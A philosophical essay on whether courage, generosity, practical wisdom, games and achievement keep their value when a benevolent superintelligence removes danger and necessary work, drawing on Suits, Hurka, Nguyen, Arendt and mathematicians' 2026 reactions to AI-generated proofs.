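Welfarists will reply that if removing each danger made people better off, removing all of them did too. Perfectionists can answer that a life needs some occasions for courage but not many, so the last few to be removed are worth far more than the first few thousand. That would be a reason to replace them with harmless occasions for courage, but it wouldn't justify letting people die from dangers we could prevent.

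### What would be left of each virtue

The machine can remove most physical danger, and with it the need for the kind of courage that saves lives. Joan would still need courage to tell her sister that she had behaved badly. The machine could predict her sister's reaction, but if it predicted a quarrel, Joan would still have to face it. If the residents still die, they also need courage to face their own deaths and those of their friends.

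Generosity usually involves giving people something they lack. If Joan brings Farida a loaf of bread, the machine will replace whatever Joan gives up, and Farida could have had an equally good loaf without her. But Hume's optimism is partly justified, because people would still have time and attention to give, and Joan can't spend the same evening alone with each of two friends. Kindness might take less thought, though. Foot says a truly charitable person takes the trouble to learn first aid. Nobody in the harbour town needs to, so people there can be kind while knowing very little about how to help.

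Abundance would end quarrels over bread, but only one person can play the lead in Joan's play, and only one family can live in the house nearest the lighthouse. The residents therefore still need to be fair to one another and keep their promises.

Hume's theory has a more worrying implication for how the machine treats the residents. He imagines rational creatures living among us, so weak they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would have to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only by our permission. The residents are in the same position. A benevolent machine would be kind to them, but on Hume's account it could do them no injustice, even if it took their houses. This seems a good reason to doubt his account, since helpless people need justice most.

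Practical wisdom is the virtue of planning one's life and conduct well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot divides it into two parts. One is knowing how to achieve good general ends, such as friendship and bringing up children, and the machine could supply that knowledge on request. The other is knowing what different ends are worth, for example that someone who sacrifices good relationships for fame has wasted her life. Foot thinks this second part involves what people are attached to as well as what they judge to be true. The machine could convince Nell that her friends matter more than being admired, and she might still neglect them. So each resident has to have this part of wisdom herself.

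### Needing one particular person

Even a machine that could provide anything perfectly can't meet every need. It could give Farida better advice than her friends do and tell her better jokes. But if she wants Joan to come and see her, she wants Joan's attention, which only Joan can give.

Needs like this are an important exception to the rule that little depends on what Joan does. If she never visits, Farida will be hurt. Joan also has to use her faculties to visit well, by noticing that Farida is unhappy, guessing why, and deciding whether to mention it. If the machine told her what to say throughout, Farida would get much of the machine's attention and less of Joan's.

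The machine could send a perfect imitation of Joan, which would satisfy a hedonist but wouldn't give Farida what she wanted. It could also change Farida so that she no longer minded who came, which would remove the need without meeting it. Or she might simply come to prefer the machine's company. Only Joan can meet this need, but Farida may not go on having it.

A newborn baby needs milk and warmth, and a machine could provide both more reliably than a tired father. The baby doesn't yet want him in particular. Nussbaum says that all human beings begin as hungry babies, aware of their own helplessness and of how close their caregivers are. Children probably become attached to their parents partly because their parents look after them. If a machine provides all the care, the child may never need this father more than any other friendly adult.

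Adults may form some of their attachments in the same way. Two sisters may be close because each once nursed the other through an illness, even though any competent person could have done it. In a passage quoted by Farrell (2013), Nussbaum says that infants can't imagine human interdependency, in which people meet one another's needs, and that to expect to be "continually completed" is to expect to be above the human lot. The machine continually meets the residents' needs, so Nell and her friends have never had to rely on one another, though they enjoy one another's company.

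The machine could leave some of this care to people. This would differ from keeping disease going for the sake of surgeons, because the baby will be hungry whoever feeds it. The father's care might be slightly worse than the machine's, but the child could gain more from the attachment than it lost through a late feed, in which case even a welfarist could prefer the father.

### Losing the occasion and losing the virtue

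A retired lifeboatman who hasn't seen a wreck for ten years may be as brave as ever. He no longer has occasion to show courage, but he has kept the disposition, because he would still put to sea if someone needed him. The moral deskilling that worries Vallor would take away the disposition itself. The lifeboatman's grandchildren may never do anything cowardly, but only because nothing frightening ever happens to them. If people build up virtues through experience, as Annas says, the grandchildren may never become brave.

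If nobody needed courage, it would be hard to tell who had it. Aristotle thinks perfect virtue requires both the will and the deed, and he observes that wishes are hard to detect, since even unjust people pretend to want to act justly. A brave person and a coward might then spend identical days, and might not know themselves whether they were brave.

Still, a virtue need not be as idle as an unused skill, because it includes feelings as well as actions. A generous woman is glad rather than envious when someone else's play succeeds. Nussbaum's list of areas in which everyone behaves well or badly includes people's attitudes to the good and bad fortune of others. The residents can exercise this part of virtue every day, even if nobody needs anything from them. Courage is harder to keep up without danger. The lifeboat crew might have to go on rowing out in bad weather even with nobody to rescue.

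## Can games and chosen difficulty replace needed work?

A lifeboat crew that rows out in a gale with nobody to rescue is taking on a hardship it could avoid. People often do this for fun. Golfers, for example, spend a morning hitting a ball into eighteen holes when they could drop it in by hand. If the residents of the harbour town treated seamanship, farming and carpentry the same way, they might keep using most of their faculties even though nobody needed the results.

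The philosopher Bernard Suits developed this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue that sides with Aesop's grasshopper, who plays all summer and starves in winter, against the hard-working ant. Hurka and Tasioulas debate what makes games worth playing in *Games and the Good*, and Hurka starts from Suits's definition of playing a game, which Suits shortens to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer must use clubs and play the ball where it lies. The players accept these rules because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine.

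By this definition, Joan's council may be playing a game whenever it meets. It tries to work out a sound harbour budget without copying the machine's, the way people do a crossword without looking up the answers.

### When everything becomes a game

*From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (Hurka, 2019) describes a utopia imagined by Suits in which people can instantly have anything they want, such as a beautiful house or a complete scientific understanding of the universe. Suits thinks people would eventually go back to doing things the hard way. One of his characters could order a house by telepathy but takes up carpentry because it requires more skill. Suits concludes that playing games is the highest good because it is what everyone would do once nothing else needed doing.

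That conclusion is too strong, because even if games were the last activity left, they might not be the best one, and the harbour town also has friendship and conversation. Ridge (2021) makes a more modest and defensible claim in *Games and the Good Life*, arguing that games are an unusually resilient source of value because they don't depend on scarcity. The aim of work is to remove the need for it, as in preventive medicine, but golf would be just as hard in a world where everyone had enough to eat. Ridge finds this hopeful, because it means people don't need disease and disaster to have worthwhile lives.

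Suits himself was less sure. At the end of his book, in a passage Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, some utopians decide that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They delude themselves into thinking that houses made by people are more valuable than those made by computers. They persuade others, and eventually they ban the computers. In time, everyone comes to see carpentry and science as vital, and games become mere pastimes again.

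Once the ban is in force, the utopians are partly right, because nobody will have a house unless somebody builds it. But the ban prohibits the most efficient method, and they adopted it for the sake of the activity it made possible. So the whole society is playing a game, and carpentry seems like ordinary work only because people have forgotten why they passed the law. They wanted a necessary obstacle, but by Suits's definition no game can provide one.

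### What difficulty is worth

Hurka thinks that difficult activities are good in themselves. Starting a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale, and tying a shoelace is not normally an achievement at all. He explains these differences mainly by difficulty, which he understands largely as complexity. A good game is difficult in this way. Golf requires long drives, accurate putting and decisions about strategy, whereas rock, paper, scissors requires almost nothing.

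Playing for love of the game adds a second good. Hurka holds that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is also good. Another person's happiness is good, for example, so the pleasure a benevolent person takes in it is good too. An amateur who accepts the rules of golf because they make it hard does something good and loves it for the right reason. A professional who plays only for money gets only the first good. Since nobody in the harbour town has to earn money, nearly all its golfers would be amateurs.

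On this view, the value of a game lies entirely in the process, because the result, such as a ball in a hole, is worth nothing. Aristotle thought that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity. Hurka contrasts Aristotle's view with a modern one that he finds in Karl Marx, among others. Marx expected people to keep wanting productive work after scarcity ended, even though they would no longer care about the product as such.

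But Hurka also admits that games are a lesser good in one respect. If two activities are equally difficult and only one has a good result, that one is better in itself as well as more useful. He thinks we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but not as much as Nelson Mandela. Utopians who could produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button could still go through every step of farming or medicine, but they would miss the good of actually feeding or curing anyone.

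How much people would lose in Suits's utopia depends on how much value being needed adds to their work. If a farmer today and a farmer in the utopia both have goals with the same structure as Joan's, each scores 17 points, but today's farmer also earns a bonus because people would go hungry without the crop. If the bonus is three points, the utopian keeps 85% of the value of farming, and if it is 17 points, only half. Hurka doesn't give a figure, but he says the value of difficult play can help make utopia better on balance than any world where people's work is needed. He compares the loss to the absence of compassion for real pain in G. E. Moore's best possible world, where nobody would be in pain.

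The bonus need not disappear completely. Hurka describes the missing good as producing good things "that would not otherwise exist". Joan still does this when she visits Farida, who wants Joan's company and nobody else's.

### Joe and the blades of grass

Unlike Hurka, the philosopher John Tasioulas thinks the basic good in games is play rather than achievement. He thinks achievement in a game usually matters because the game is worth playing anyway. Ridge reports that Tasioulas points to games that have little to do with achievement, such as blind man's buff or a pensioner's weekly bingo. Tasioulas suspects Hurka of defending games in the spirit of the work ethic.

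Tasioulas's main counterexample is Joe, who spends his life counting the blades of grass on lawns. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and can count and remember ten times as many lawns a year as an amateur. He finds this fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it. Tasioulas sees almost no value in what Joe has done, even though it is difficult. If Joe counted grass for only a week each year, enjoyed it, and competed with his neighbours at an annual festival, his skill would begin to look like a real achievement.

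Ridge agrees that difficulty needs some other value to make it worthwhile, but he doesn't think that value always has to be play. It could be the beauty of a chess combination or a benefit such as physical fitness. In the harbour town, the machine can keep everyone fit and alert while they sleep, so the value of games there would have to come more from fun, beauty and company. A resident who practised the violin grimly for ten hours a day, just to have something difficult to do, might be no better off than Joe.

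Joe fares better under Gwen Bradford's theory. In *Achievement* (2015), she argues that an achievement exercises two characteristic human capacities. Competently bringing about a result takes rationality, and overcoming difficulty takes will. Exercising both together is worth more than the sum of the two. An achievement can have value without a good goal, though a good goal adds to it. Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, explains that Bradford measures difficulty by how intense the effort is and how long it lasts, whereas Hurka measures it by complexity. So a long-distance runner who keeps going through exhaustion may rate highly on Bradford's measure, even though running is a simple activity.

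Ridge objects that Bradford's argument depends on the *excellent* exercise of the will, and that straining at something worthless may not be excellent. He mentions a man who grew his fingernails to a total of more than nine metres, although it caused him constant pain and he could no longer open his left hand. Ridge accepts that the man's perseverance is a virtue but sees no value in what he did with it. He says the virtue would have been just as valuable if the man had never had a chance to show it. If the same is true of judgment, Farida's would be just as valuable if she never had a chance to use it.

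The disagreement matters less for most of the town's games than for Joe, because all three philosophers can approve of an absorbing, sociable game that is hard to play well. They differ over whether difficulty alone makes a game valuable, and Joe's case suggests that it adds little value or none. But even Tasioulas doesn't offer play as a full replacement for work. In an essay on AI, he suggests that the core value of work is achievement, which he describes as using human powers to meet difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end" (Tasioulas 2024). Bingo won't restore that kind of achievement when a machine has already secured most worthwhile ends.

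### Goals on loan

Counting grass is also ugly and dull, which Hurka's account has trouble explaining. Nguyen points out in *Defending Games* that rock climbing guidebooks often rate each climb for both difficulty and quality. Some easy climbs get four stars for quality and some very hard ones get none, and many climbers travel a long way for the highly rated ones. Nguyen also quotes a critic who gave one very complicated railway board game 9.5 out of 10 and another that was about as hard 3.5.

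Nguyen thinks much of the value of games lies in the beauty players experience in their own actions. A climber may feel that her movements fit the rock exactly, or that a problem needs all her ability. This often happens in what Nguyen calls striving play, in which people temporarily take up a goal for the sake of the struggle. They care intensely about winning, but only until the game ends. Games can therefore let people try different ways of acting, from ruthless calculation to delicate balance.

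In *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, Hurka (2021) replies that a novice on an easy climb may be just as stretched as an expert on a hard one, so Nguyen's account gives the novice little reason to improve. Nguyen accepts that the novice may have the more valuable experience. Hurka also argues that the same experiences would be far less valuable in Nozick's experience machine, where nobody meets a real challenge.

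Nguyen's account raises a different problem for practical reason. Hurka notes that, on Nguyen's view, a game gives its players a single aim, which frees them from the everyday need to balance conflicting values. That is restful, but such balancing is a large part of practical reason. A chess player thinks hard about how to win without considering whether winning is worth it. Joan's life exercises more of the faculty than a chess tournament would, because she has to decide whether to spend the evening at rehearsal or with her sister. If games are to keep practical reason in use, people must also choose among them, invent some of their own, and decide how much of their lives to give them.

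### Artificial and natural purposes

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes artificial purposes, which people take on just to have a purpose, from natural ones, which they have for other reasons. Getting a ball round a golf course is an artificial purpose. Keeping a promise to a friend or honouring a dead parent could be a natural one, even in deep redundancy, if it matters that a particular person does it.

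The distinction between natural and artificial purposes is useful, but where a purpose comes from doesn't settle how good it is to pursue. Many people take up a hobby because they have nothing to do and end up loving it. An artificial purpose can also create natural ones. Joan may have thought of staging a play only to fill her winter, but once six actors have learned their parts, she has a reason not to let them down, even if she loses interest in the play.

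*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) takes a more optimistic view, defending what Danaher calls the "ludic life", a life made up largely of games. He accepts that a basic income would replace people's wages but not the sense of purpose that many get from their jobs, and he argues against despairing over this. His case is stronger for shallow redundancy than for deep redundancy, in which games would have to fill much more of the week.

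We may not be able to imagine what a life devoted to games would be like. Danaher writes on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that anyone who offers a blueprint for utopia, as Suits does, has to make it intelligible and attractive. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, argues that Suits fails this test because a culture in which nobody needs to do anything is so unlike ours that we can't know what its games would be. Yorke concludes that we have no good reason to accept that playing them would be the ideal life.

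Yorke is right that we can't know a life of games would be ideal, but people don't need to foresee particular games to expect good ones. Someone in 1800 couldn't have described a video game but could reasonably have predicted that people would keep inventing games they enjoyed. We can be less confident that new games would hold people's interest for centuries if a superintelligence greatly lengthened their lives.

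### A helicopter on call

Suppose Joan climbs a cliff that her grandmother once climbed, using the same holds in the same order. Once her grandmother was halfway up, she had to get herself off the cliff, but Joan can have a helicopter collect her at any moment just by asking.

The two climbs are equally good by Hurka's measure of complexity. Climbers today turn down easier ways to the top, and Hurka says a mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride. But it is easier to refuse a ride at the bottom than at every hold. Joan has to resist a temptation her grandmother never had, so on Bradford's account her climb may take even more will.

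Yet Joan uses her will differently from her grandmother, who could decide once to climb and then think only about how. Joan has to keep deciding whether to climb, and her main reason for going on is that she wants to. That reason weakens as she gets tired and frightened, which is when she most needs it. Her grandmother kept going to get home alive, and being tired didn't weaken that reason. So someone could spend a lifetime on hard games without ever learning to keep doing something necessary after she has stopped wanting to.

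Games don't easily reproduce that kind of pressure. Hurka observes that most people can't feel seriously stressed by a temporary wish to win, and need something more at stake, such as money or a career. The golfer Lee Trevino said that pressure is playing for five dollars with only two in your pocket, but no debt could ruin anyone in the harbour town. Players sometimes care a great deal about a game with nothing at stake, and Baron-Schmitt, in *Games, Make-Believe, and the Value of Achievement*, suggests that they care because they make believe that the outcome matters. That may work for an afternoon, but keeping it up for a lifetime would come close to the delusion of Suits's carpenters.

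Joan could try to make the obstacle real by telling the machine to ignore her calls until evening. She would then have to finish the climb or find her own way down, and unlike a difficulty that a ruler had secretly arranged for her, this one would be her own choice. But a benevolent machine would still catch her if she fell, so she couldn't bring back the danger unless the machine agreed to let her die.

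Gingerich would question whether Joan should want the obstacle to be necessary. He argues that games are valuable partly because people feel free when they play something they don't have to play. Games also let people see their decisions through to a clear result, which is rare elsewhere. A chess player knows when the game is over, while someone who works to save the canals of Venice may never know whether they are safe. On this view, the helicopter doesn't make Joan's climb less valuable, since her freedom to stop is part of what makes it worth doing.

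This is a good defence of a game someone plays on a Sunday after a week of work. It is less convincing when every day is free, because free time may feel free partly by contrast with time that isn't. It also doesn't answer people who miss being needed, because their complaint isn't a lack of freedom.

Joan could get closer to her grandmother's position by climbing with a partner. Suppose Colin has trained all year to reach the top with her and can't do it without someone else on the rope. If Joan called the helicopter, she would end his climb as well as her own. Although the machine could take them both off the cliff in a minute, only Colin can release her from her promise to him.

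## Does it matter if a machine does everything better?

The machine that can take Joan and Colin off the cliff could presumably also climb it faster and more gracefully than they can. A robot that surpassed them at climbing would threaten their climb in a different way from a helicopter, which makes climbing unnecessary for reaching the top.

Being surpassed and being unnecessary can each happen without the other. A village doctor knows less than a specialist, but her patients still need her because the specialist isn't there. The world's best yo-yo player is unsurpassed, but nobody needs yo-yo tricks. A superintelligence would surpass people and make them unnecessary at the same time, so it is easy to blame one for a loss that comes from the other.

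Running suggests that being surpassed by a machine does little harm on its own. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer point out that a Bugatti Chiron could cover the distance of a marathon in about 12 minutes. Sebastian Sawe took just under two hours to run the London Marathon, about ten times as long, and nobody admires him less for it. But cars don't run, so the comparison hardly bothers us. Chess is a harder test because a program plays the same game as a person.

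### Four standards of excellence

Joan might play chess well by one standard and badly by another. Her absolute level is how well she plays, regardless of how well others play. Her rank is her place among all players, human or artificial. She can also compare her play with the human norm, or with her own potential, which is the best she could do with training and effort.

| Standard | When a superintelligence arrives | If everyone then stops practising |
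|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | Stays the same | Falls |
| Rank among all agents | Falls | May stay the same |
| Norm for the species | Stays the same | May stay the same, because the norm falls too |
| Own potential | Stays the same, unless the machine raises what she could do | She falls further short of it |

When a machine does everything better than Joan, only her rank has to fall, and rank is a strange measure of excellence. She could raise her rank at chess by switching the machine off, without playing any better, and a thousand copies of the machine would push her down a thousand places. People may reasonably want to be champion, but that is different from wanting to play better chess. Hurka's scoring rule ignores rank, so Joan's play about the harbour would have earned the same 17 points even if the machine had written a hundred better ones.

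The last column shows a weakness in the species norm. If everyone in the harbour town let their judgment decay as Arthur did, Arthur would be normal by that norm. A defender could base the norm on what healthy people can develop instead of what most have developed, but that comes close to judging people by their potential.

### Why compare people with people?

Philosophers have mostly discussed species norms when writing about animals and disability. Peter Vallentyne argued that if everyone should be equally well off, and "everyone" includes mice, people would have to give up vast resources for them, because even a healthy mouse has far less well-being than almost any human. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the mouse isn't badly off in the relevant sense, because it is doing well for a mouse. If that is right, people don't become badly off when a machine arrives that is as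 far beyond them in its powers as they are beyond mice.

Jeff McMahan raised a difficulty for this answer. He imagined a chimpanzee who is given a treatment that raises his mind to roughly the level of a human child's, and who then suffers brain damage that returns him to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. He is doing fine by the norm for his species, yet he has plainly suffered a misfortune. McMahan concludes that we should judge misfortune by the individual's own capacities and potential. This view is uncomfortable too, because it implies that someone born with a severe cognitive impairment, who never had the potential for more, isn't unfortunate in that respect.

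Potential seems the better standard for judging how well Joan's life is going. It explains why Arthur's decline matters even if everyone else declines with him, and it doesn't imply that Joan is worse off when a machine outplays her. But as with Bostrom's space heater, potential can't include everything that technology could add. The natural limit is what Joan could develop by human means, so the standard still depends on her species, but only to define what counts as potential.

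None of this makes Joan's chess better. Someone who cares only that the world contains brilliant games will get more of them from machines, and has no reason to put human players in a separate category.

### Chess and Go

The strongest chess engines are roughly 800 Elo points ahead of the strongest people, although the comparison is inexact because the two rarely play each other. A player rated that far below an opponent can expect about one point from a hundred games. Yet Kempes and Krakauer report that more people play chess now than ever before. Chess.com has passed 150 million members, tournament play has grown, and grandmasters use engines as coaches.

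Membership figures count accounts, not regular players, and the internet would probably have attracted many new players anyway. Still, the growth shows that people want to keep playing a game that machines play far better. Their games could nonetheless be worth less than before, because people can enthusiastically do things of little value.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and more moves that nobody had made before, and the improvement was associated with this novelty.

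So the professionals got better just as the programs overtook them. A historical comparison can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though it is hard to think of a more likely cause. It is less clear how much of the novelty came from the players, because a move that was new to human Go may still have come from a program.

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired in 2019, he explained that he would no longer be at the top even if he became the number one human player. He was judging himself by his rank among all players, human or machine, and by that standard he was right. His decision shows how much rank can motivate someone, but it doesn't show that Go had become less worth playing. A desire theorist would say that Lee still lost something, because he had wanted to be the best and no longer could be.

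### Mathematicians in 2026

Over a few months in 2026, mathematicians went through an adjustment to powerful machines that had taken chess players two decades. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

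Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Nicholas Williams felt that the ability to solve problems no longer set mathematicians apart from other people, and found this sad for those who like solving them. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, which gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Hugo Duminil-Copin found that the release included claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

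Williams and Bradford mainly describe a loss of motivation. Wilton describes something closer to a loss of value, since a shared goal can organise many people's work for years. But he also says the problems have whatever value mathematicians have given them, which suggests that mathematicians could give value to other problems.

Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, argues that a field's famous problems only mark the limits of what people currently understand. He thinks that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast project in number theory, would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. He also gives an example of how people can lose the motivation to study something that is still valuable. After a mathematician announced the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in 1983,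 most mathematicians turned to other subjects, although deep questions about these groups remained.

People can also get discouraged when other people outperform them. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) remembers fellow undergraduates who could understand new ideas but took much longer than the best students. Almost all of them gave up hope of doing research. He expects every mathematician to learn what it feels like to be unable to keep up. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik, Sahai and Xue (2026) write that if the worth of mathematics has become inseparable from producing results and displaying ability, the trouble may lie in how mathematicians think of their work.

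AI has not yet put mathematicians in the position of the harbour town's residents. The mathematician Terence Tao points out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous amounts of computation (Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*). A superintelligence might leave no problem that people could solve first.

### Being first and understanding

Chess players can preserve their game by banning engines from tournaments, because every game starts afresh and nobody knows who will win. Mathematicians could ban AI in the same way, but a ban can't undo what a machine has already proved. A mathematician who finds her own proof without reading the machine's may do something just as difficult, but she won't be the first to discover that the theorem is true. If the machine keeps its results secret, she will wrongly believe that she is the first.

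Kempes and Krakauer mention that astrobiologists face a similar thought, that some alien civilisation may already know everything human scientists hope to discover. If those aliens are far away and silent, human discoverers are not the first to know, but few would mind, because people on Earth still need someone to find the answers. If the aliens land and answer questions, discoverers lose much more, even though their rank among all intelligent beings hasn't changed. Much of the discoverers' loss therefore comes from nobody needing their discoveries, and not merely from someone else having made them first.

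A good deal of research also depends on the jobs and fame that come from being first to a result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes an essay in which Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch compare mathematicians to people in a city whose money is gold. Strangers arrive who can make gold at will, so gold can no longer serve as currency. Etingof and Gerovitch expect credit for proving theorems to lose its value in the same way. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

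Understanding something is safer from machines than being first to discover it, because any number of people can understand the same thing, and a machine that also understands it takes nothing away from them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its residue. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wants mathematicians to care less about who was first and more about explaining results and fitting them into the rest of the subject. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

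Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have valued proofs because people can understand and share them. "Empty" seems too harsh, because the proof settled a question that had been open since 1859. But mathematicians still have to find out why the hypothesis is true.

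That work began almost at once. According to McBurnett, a group at Anthropic cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page explanation. AI systems wrote the explanation under his direction, so jobs explaining theorems may be no safer than jobs proving them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues for keeping human understanding central because mathematicians could use the new ideas to do further things, but he notes that this reason does not apply to anyone happy to let AI both understand and apply them.

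Still, Joan would have to follow any explanation of the proof herself, just as Nell would have to follow an explanation of the tides. Tao warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When authors struggle with a step, their writing often shows it, so readers know where to slow down. A superintelligence that wanted Joan to learn could presumably leave the difficult steps visible.

Sahai adds a practical reason to preserve human understanding. If an AI designed a new kind of fusion power station, he would want communities of people to understand why it should be safe before anyone built it. Like Russell's worry about enfeeblement, this reason no longer applies if the machine is perfectly reliable. He also holds that human agency is fundamentally important, a reason that doesn't depend on the machine's reliability.

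### Gaps in achievement

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, examines an argument by Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm that automation can leave "achievement gaps" at work. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person's own efforts, rather than luck, produced it, how much the person put into it, and whether they did it voluntarily. Automation threatens the first three. When robots build the cars, the people who maintain the robots still contribute, but less directly, like a road crew at a concert.

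Nothing on the list depends on whether someone else could have done better. A surgeon achieves less when a robot takes over the cutting in her own operating theatre, but not when a better robot starts work in another city. Danaher and Nyholm's argument is therefore about being replaced, and it does not support the idea that being surpassed is a loss in itself.

Working alongside a machine can also make it hard to tell how much a person has achieved. Alpöge has said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The result is extremely valuable, but he gets less of the credit than if he had found the whole proof himself.

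Scripter distinguishes a weak version of the argument, that such gaps may appear, from a strong version, that work becomes less meaningful on balance. The weak version is hard to deny, but the strong one depends on what people do next. A mathematician who no longer proves theorems might achieve as much by asking better questions. In a state of deep redundancy, though, she couldn't move to other work that people needed, so the strong version is more plausible there than in today's offices and universities.

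### The word "superhuman"

Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to calling AI systems superhuman. She argues that a machine without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence isn't more than human just because it solves problems faster. She believes the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. She thinks the word "superhuman" encourages people to see themselves as slow machines and to undervalue their own agency.

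AI can do much more now than when Vallor wrote, but her distinction still holds. "Superhuman at Go" ranks ability in one activity, and nobody has to accept that such rankings measure what is good about people. Her argument is weaker against the superintelligence in the harbour town, which may be conscious, kind and wise. If it is, the residents can't take comfort in thinking it lacks what matters most about them. They would have to rely on the answer about the mouse, that a life can go well even if another being has greater powers of every sort.

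Kempes and Krakauer defend human science without claiming that people will stay ahead in anything. They think machines threaten it only if its purpose is to produce useful solutions. If aliens landed with complete knowledge, they argue, people would still have to learn to communicate with them, then spend perhaps generations learning what they knew and debating its meaning. This is a good reply to scientists who fear they will have nothing to do, but it doesn't show that the learning would be worth doing. It also assumes that learning will stay slow. In Bostrom's account of deep redundancy, a machine could write such knowledge straight into people's brains.

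If a superintelligence could solve a problem better than people could, anyone who still wanted to work through it slowly would be in the position of today's watchmakers. In 1795 a watchmaker invented the tourbillon, a rotating mechanism that corrects for the effect of gravity on pocket watches. Quartz watches keep far better time, but watchmakers still build tourbillons into wristwatches. Kempes and Krakauer write that they serve only to show the maker's skill there.

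## Does freedom from economic necessity develop human powers or let them decay?

A watchmaker today can pay his rent by selling mechanical watches to collectors. If a superintelligence provided for everyone's needs, he would have no rent to pay. He might then make better watches than ever, or he might stop making them. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether people in general would develop their abilities or let them decline if they no longer had to work.

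### Leisure as liberation

In the *Politics*, Aristotle calls leisure the first principle of all action and ranks it above occupation. He thinks happiness belongs to people at leisure, because happiness is an end and a busy person is still working toward one. Leisure, for him, is time for activities worth doing for their own sake, such as music and study, rather than rest, which only prepares people for more work. He wants schools to teach some subjects purely so that people can use this time well. The Spartans trained only for war, and Aristotle says that in peacetime they lost their edge like unused iron. He blames their lawgiver for never teaching them how to live at peace.

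Aristotle's citizens were free from necessary work because slaves did it, and Karl Marx wanted everyone to have that freedom. In *Capital Vol. III*, he writes that the "realm of freedom" begins only where labour dictated by necessity ends, and that people can then develop their powers as an end in itself. He didn't expect necessary labour to disappear, because people's wants grow along with their ability to satisfy them. He thought the practical step was a shorter working day, and he hoped people would jointly control the labour that remained. A superintelligence would give the residents of the harbour town all the free time Marx wanted, but no control over production.

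In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that, barring major wars and much population growth, people might solve the problem of subsistence within a century. They would then have to work out how to live well without struggling for a living. He dreaded the change because people were suited to that struggle by nature and habit, and he expected a general "nervous breakdown". He thought it had already begun among the wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had to cook and mend but could find nothing more amusing to do. Still, he believed people would learn to live well. In the meantime, they could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, which he thought would satisfy most people's need to be busy.

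The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more cheerful. *In Praise of Idleness* proposes a four-hour working day. Russell argues that people in cities spend their free time watching films and football because work has used up their energy, and that with more leisure they would go back to active pleasures, such as the dances peasants once had. He admits that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he is suddenly idle, so he wants education to go further and give people tastes that let them use leisure intelligently.

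Marx, Keynes and Bertrand Russell all left people some necessary work, and Aristotle's citizens took turns at governing, so none of the four was defending deep redundancy. Keynes also expected that people whose own needs were met would still have reason to work for the needs of others, but in the harbour town the machine has met everyone's needs.

### Labourers without labour

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt argues that Marx was wrong to assume that energy people didn't spend on drudgery would automatically go into "higher" activities. She claims that labourers spend their spare time only on consumption, and that their appetites grow as they get more spare time.

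Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades. A privileged few had always been free from labour, but she worried that this freedom would now come to a society that had forgotten what the freedom was for. Even presidents and kings, she writes, think of their offices as jobs, and no aristocracy remains that could revive people's other capacities. She calls the prospect "a society of laborers without labor" and thinks nothing could be worse.

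Her claim about consumption is exaggerated, because working people have also used their spare time to run choirs, allotments and evening classes. Her historical point is stronger, because people usually learn what to do with leisure from others who already know, and a society could lose that knowledge. She and Bertrand Russell agree that overworked people use their free time badly. He blames tiredness and poor schooling, which can be fixed, but she doubts that anyone is left who could fix them.

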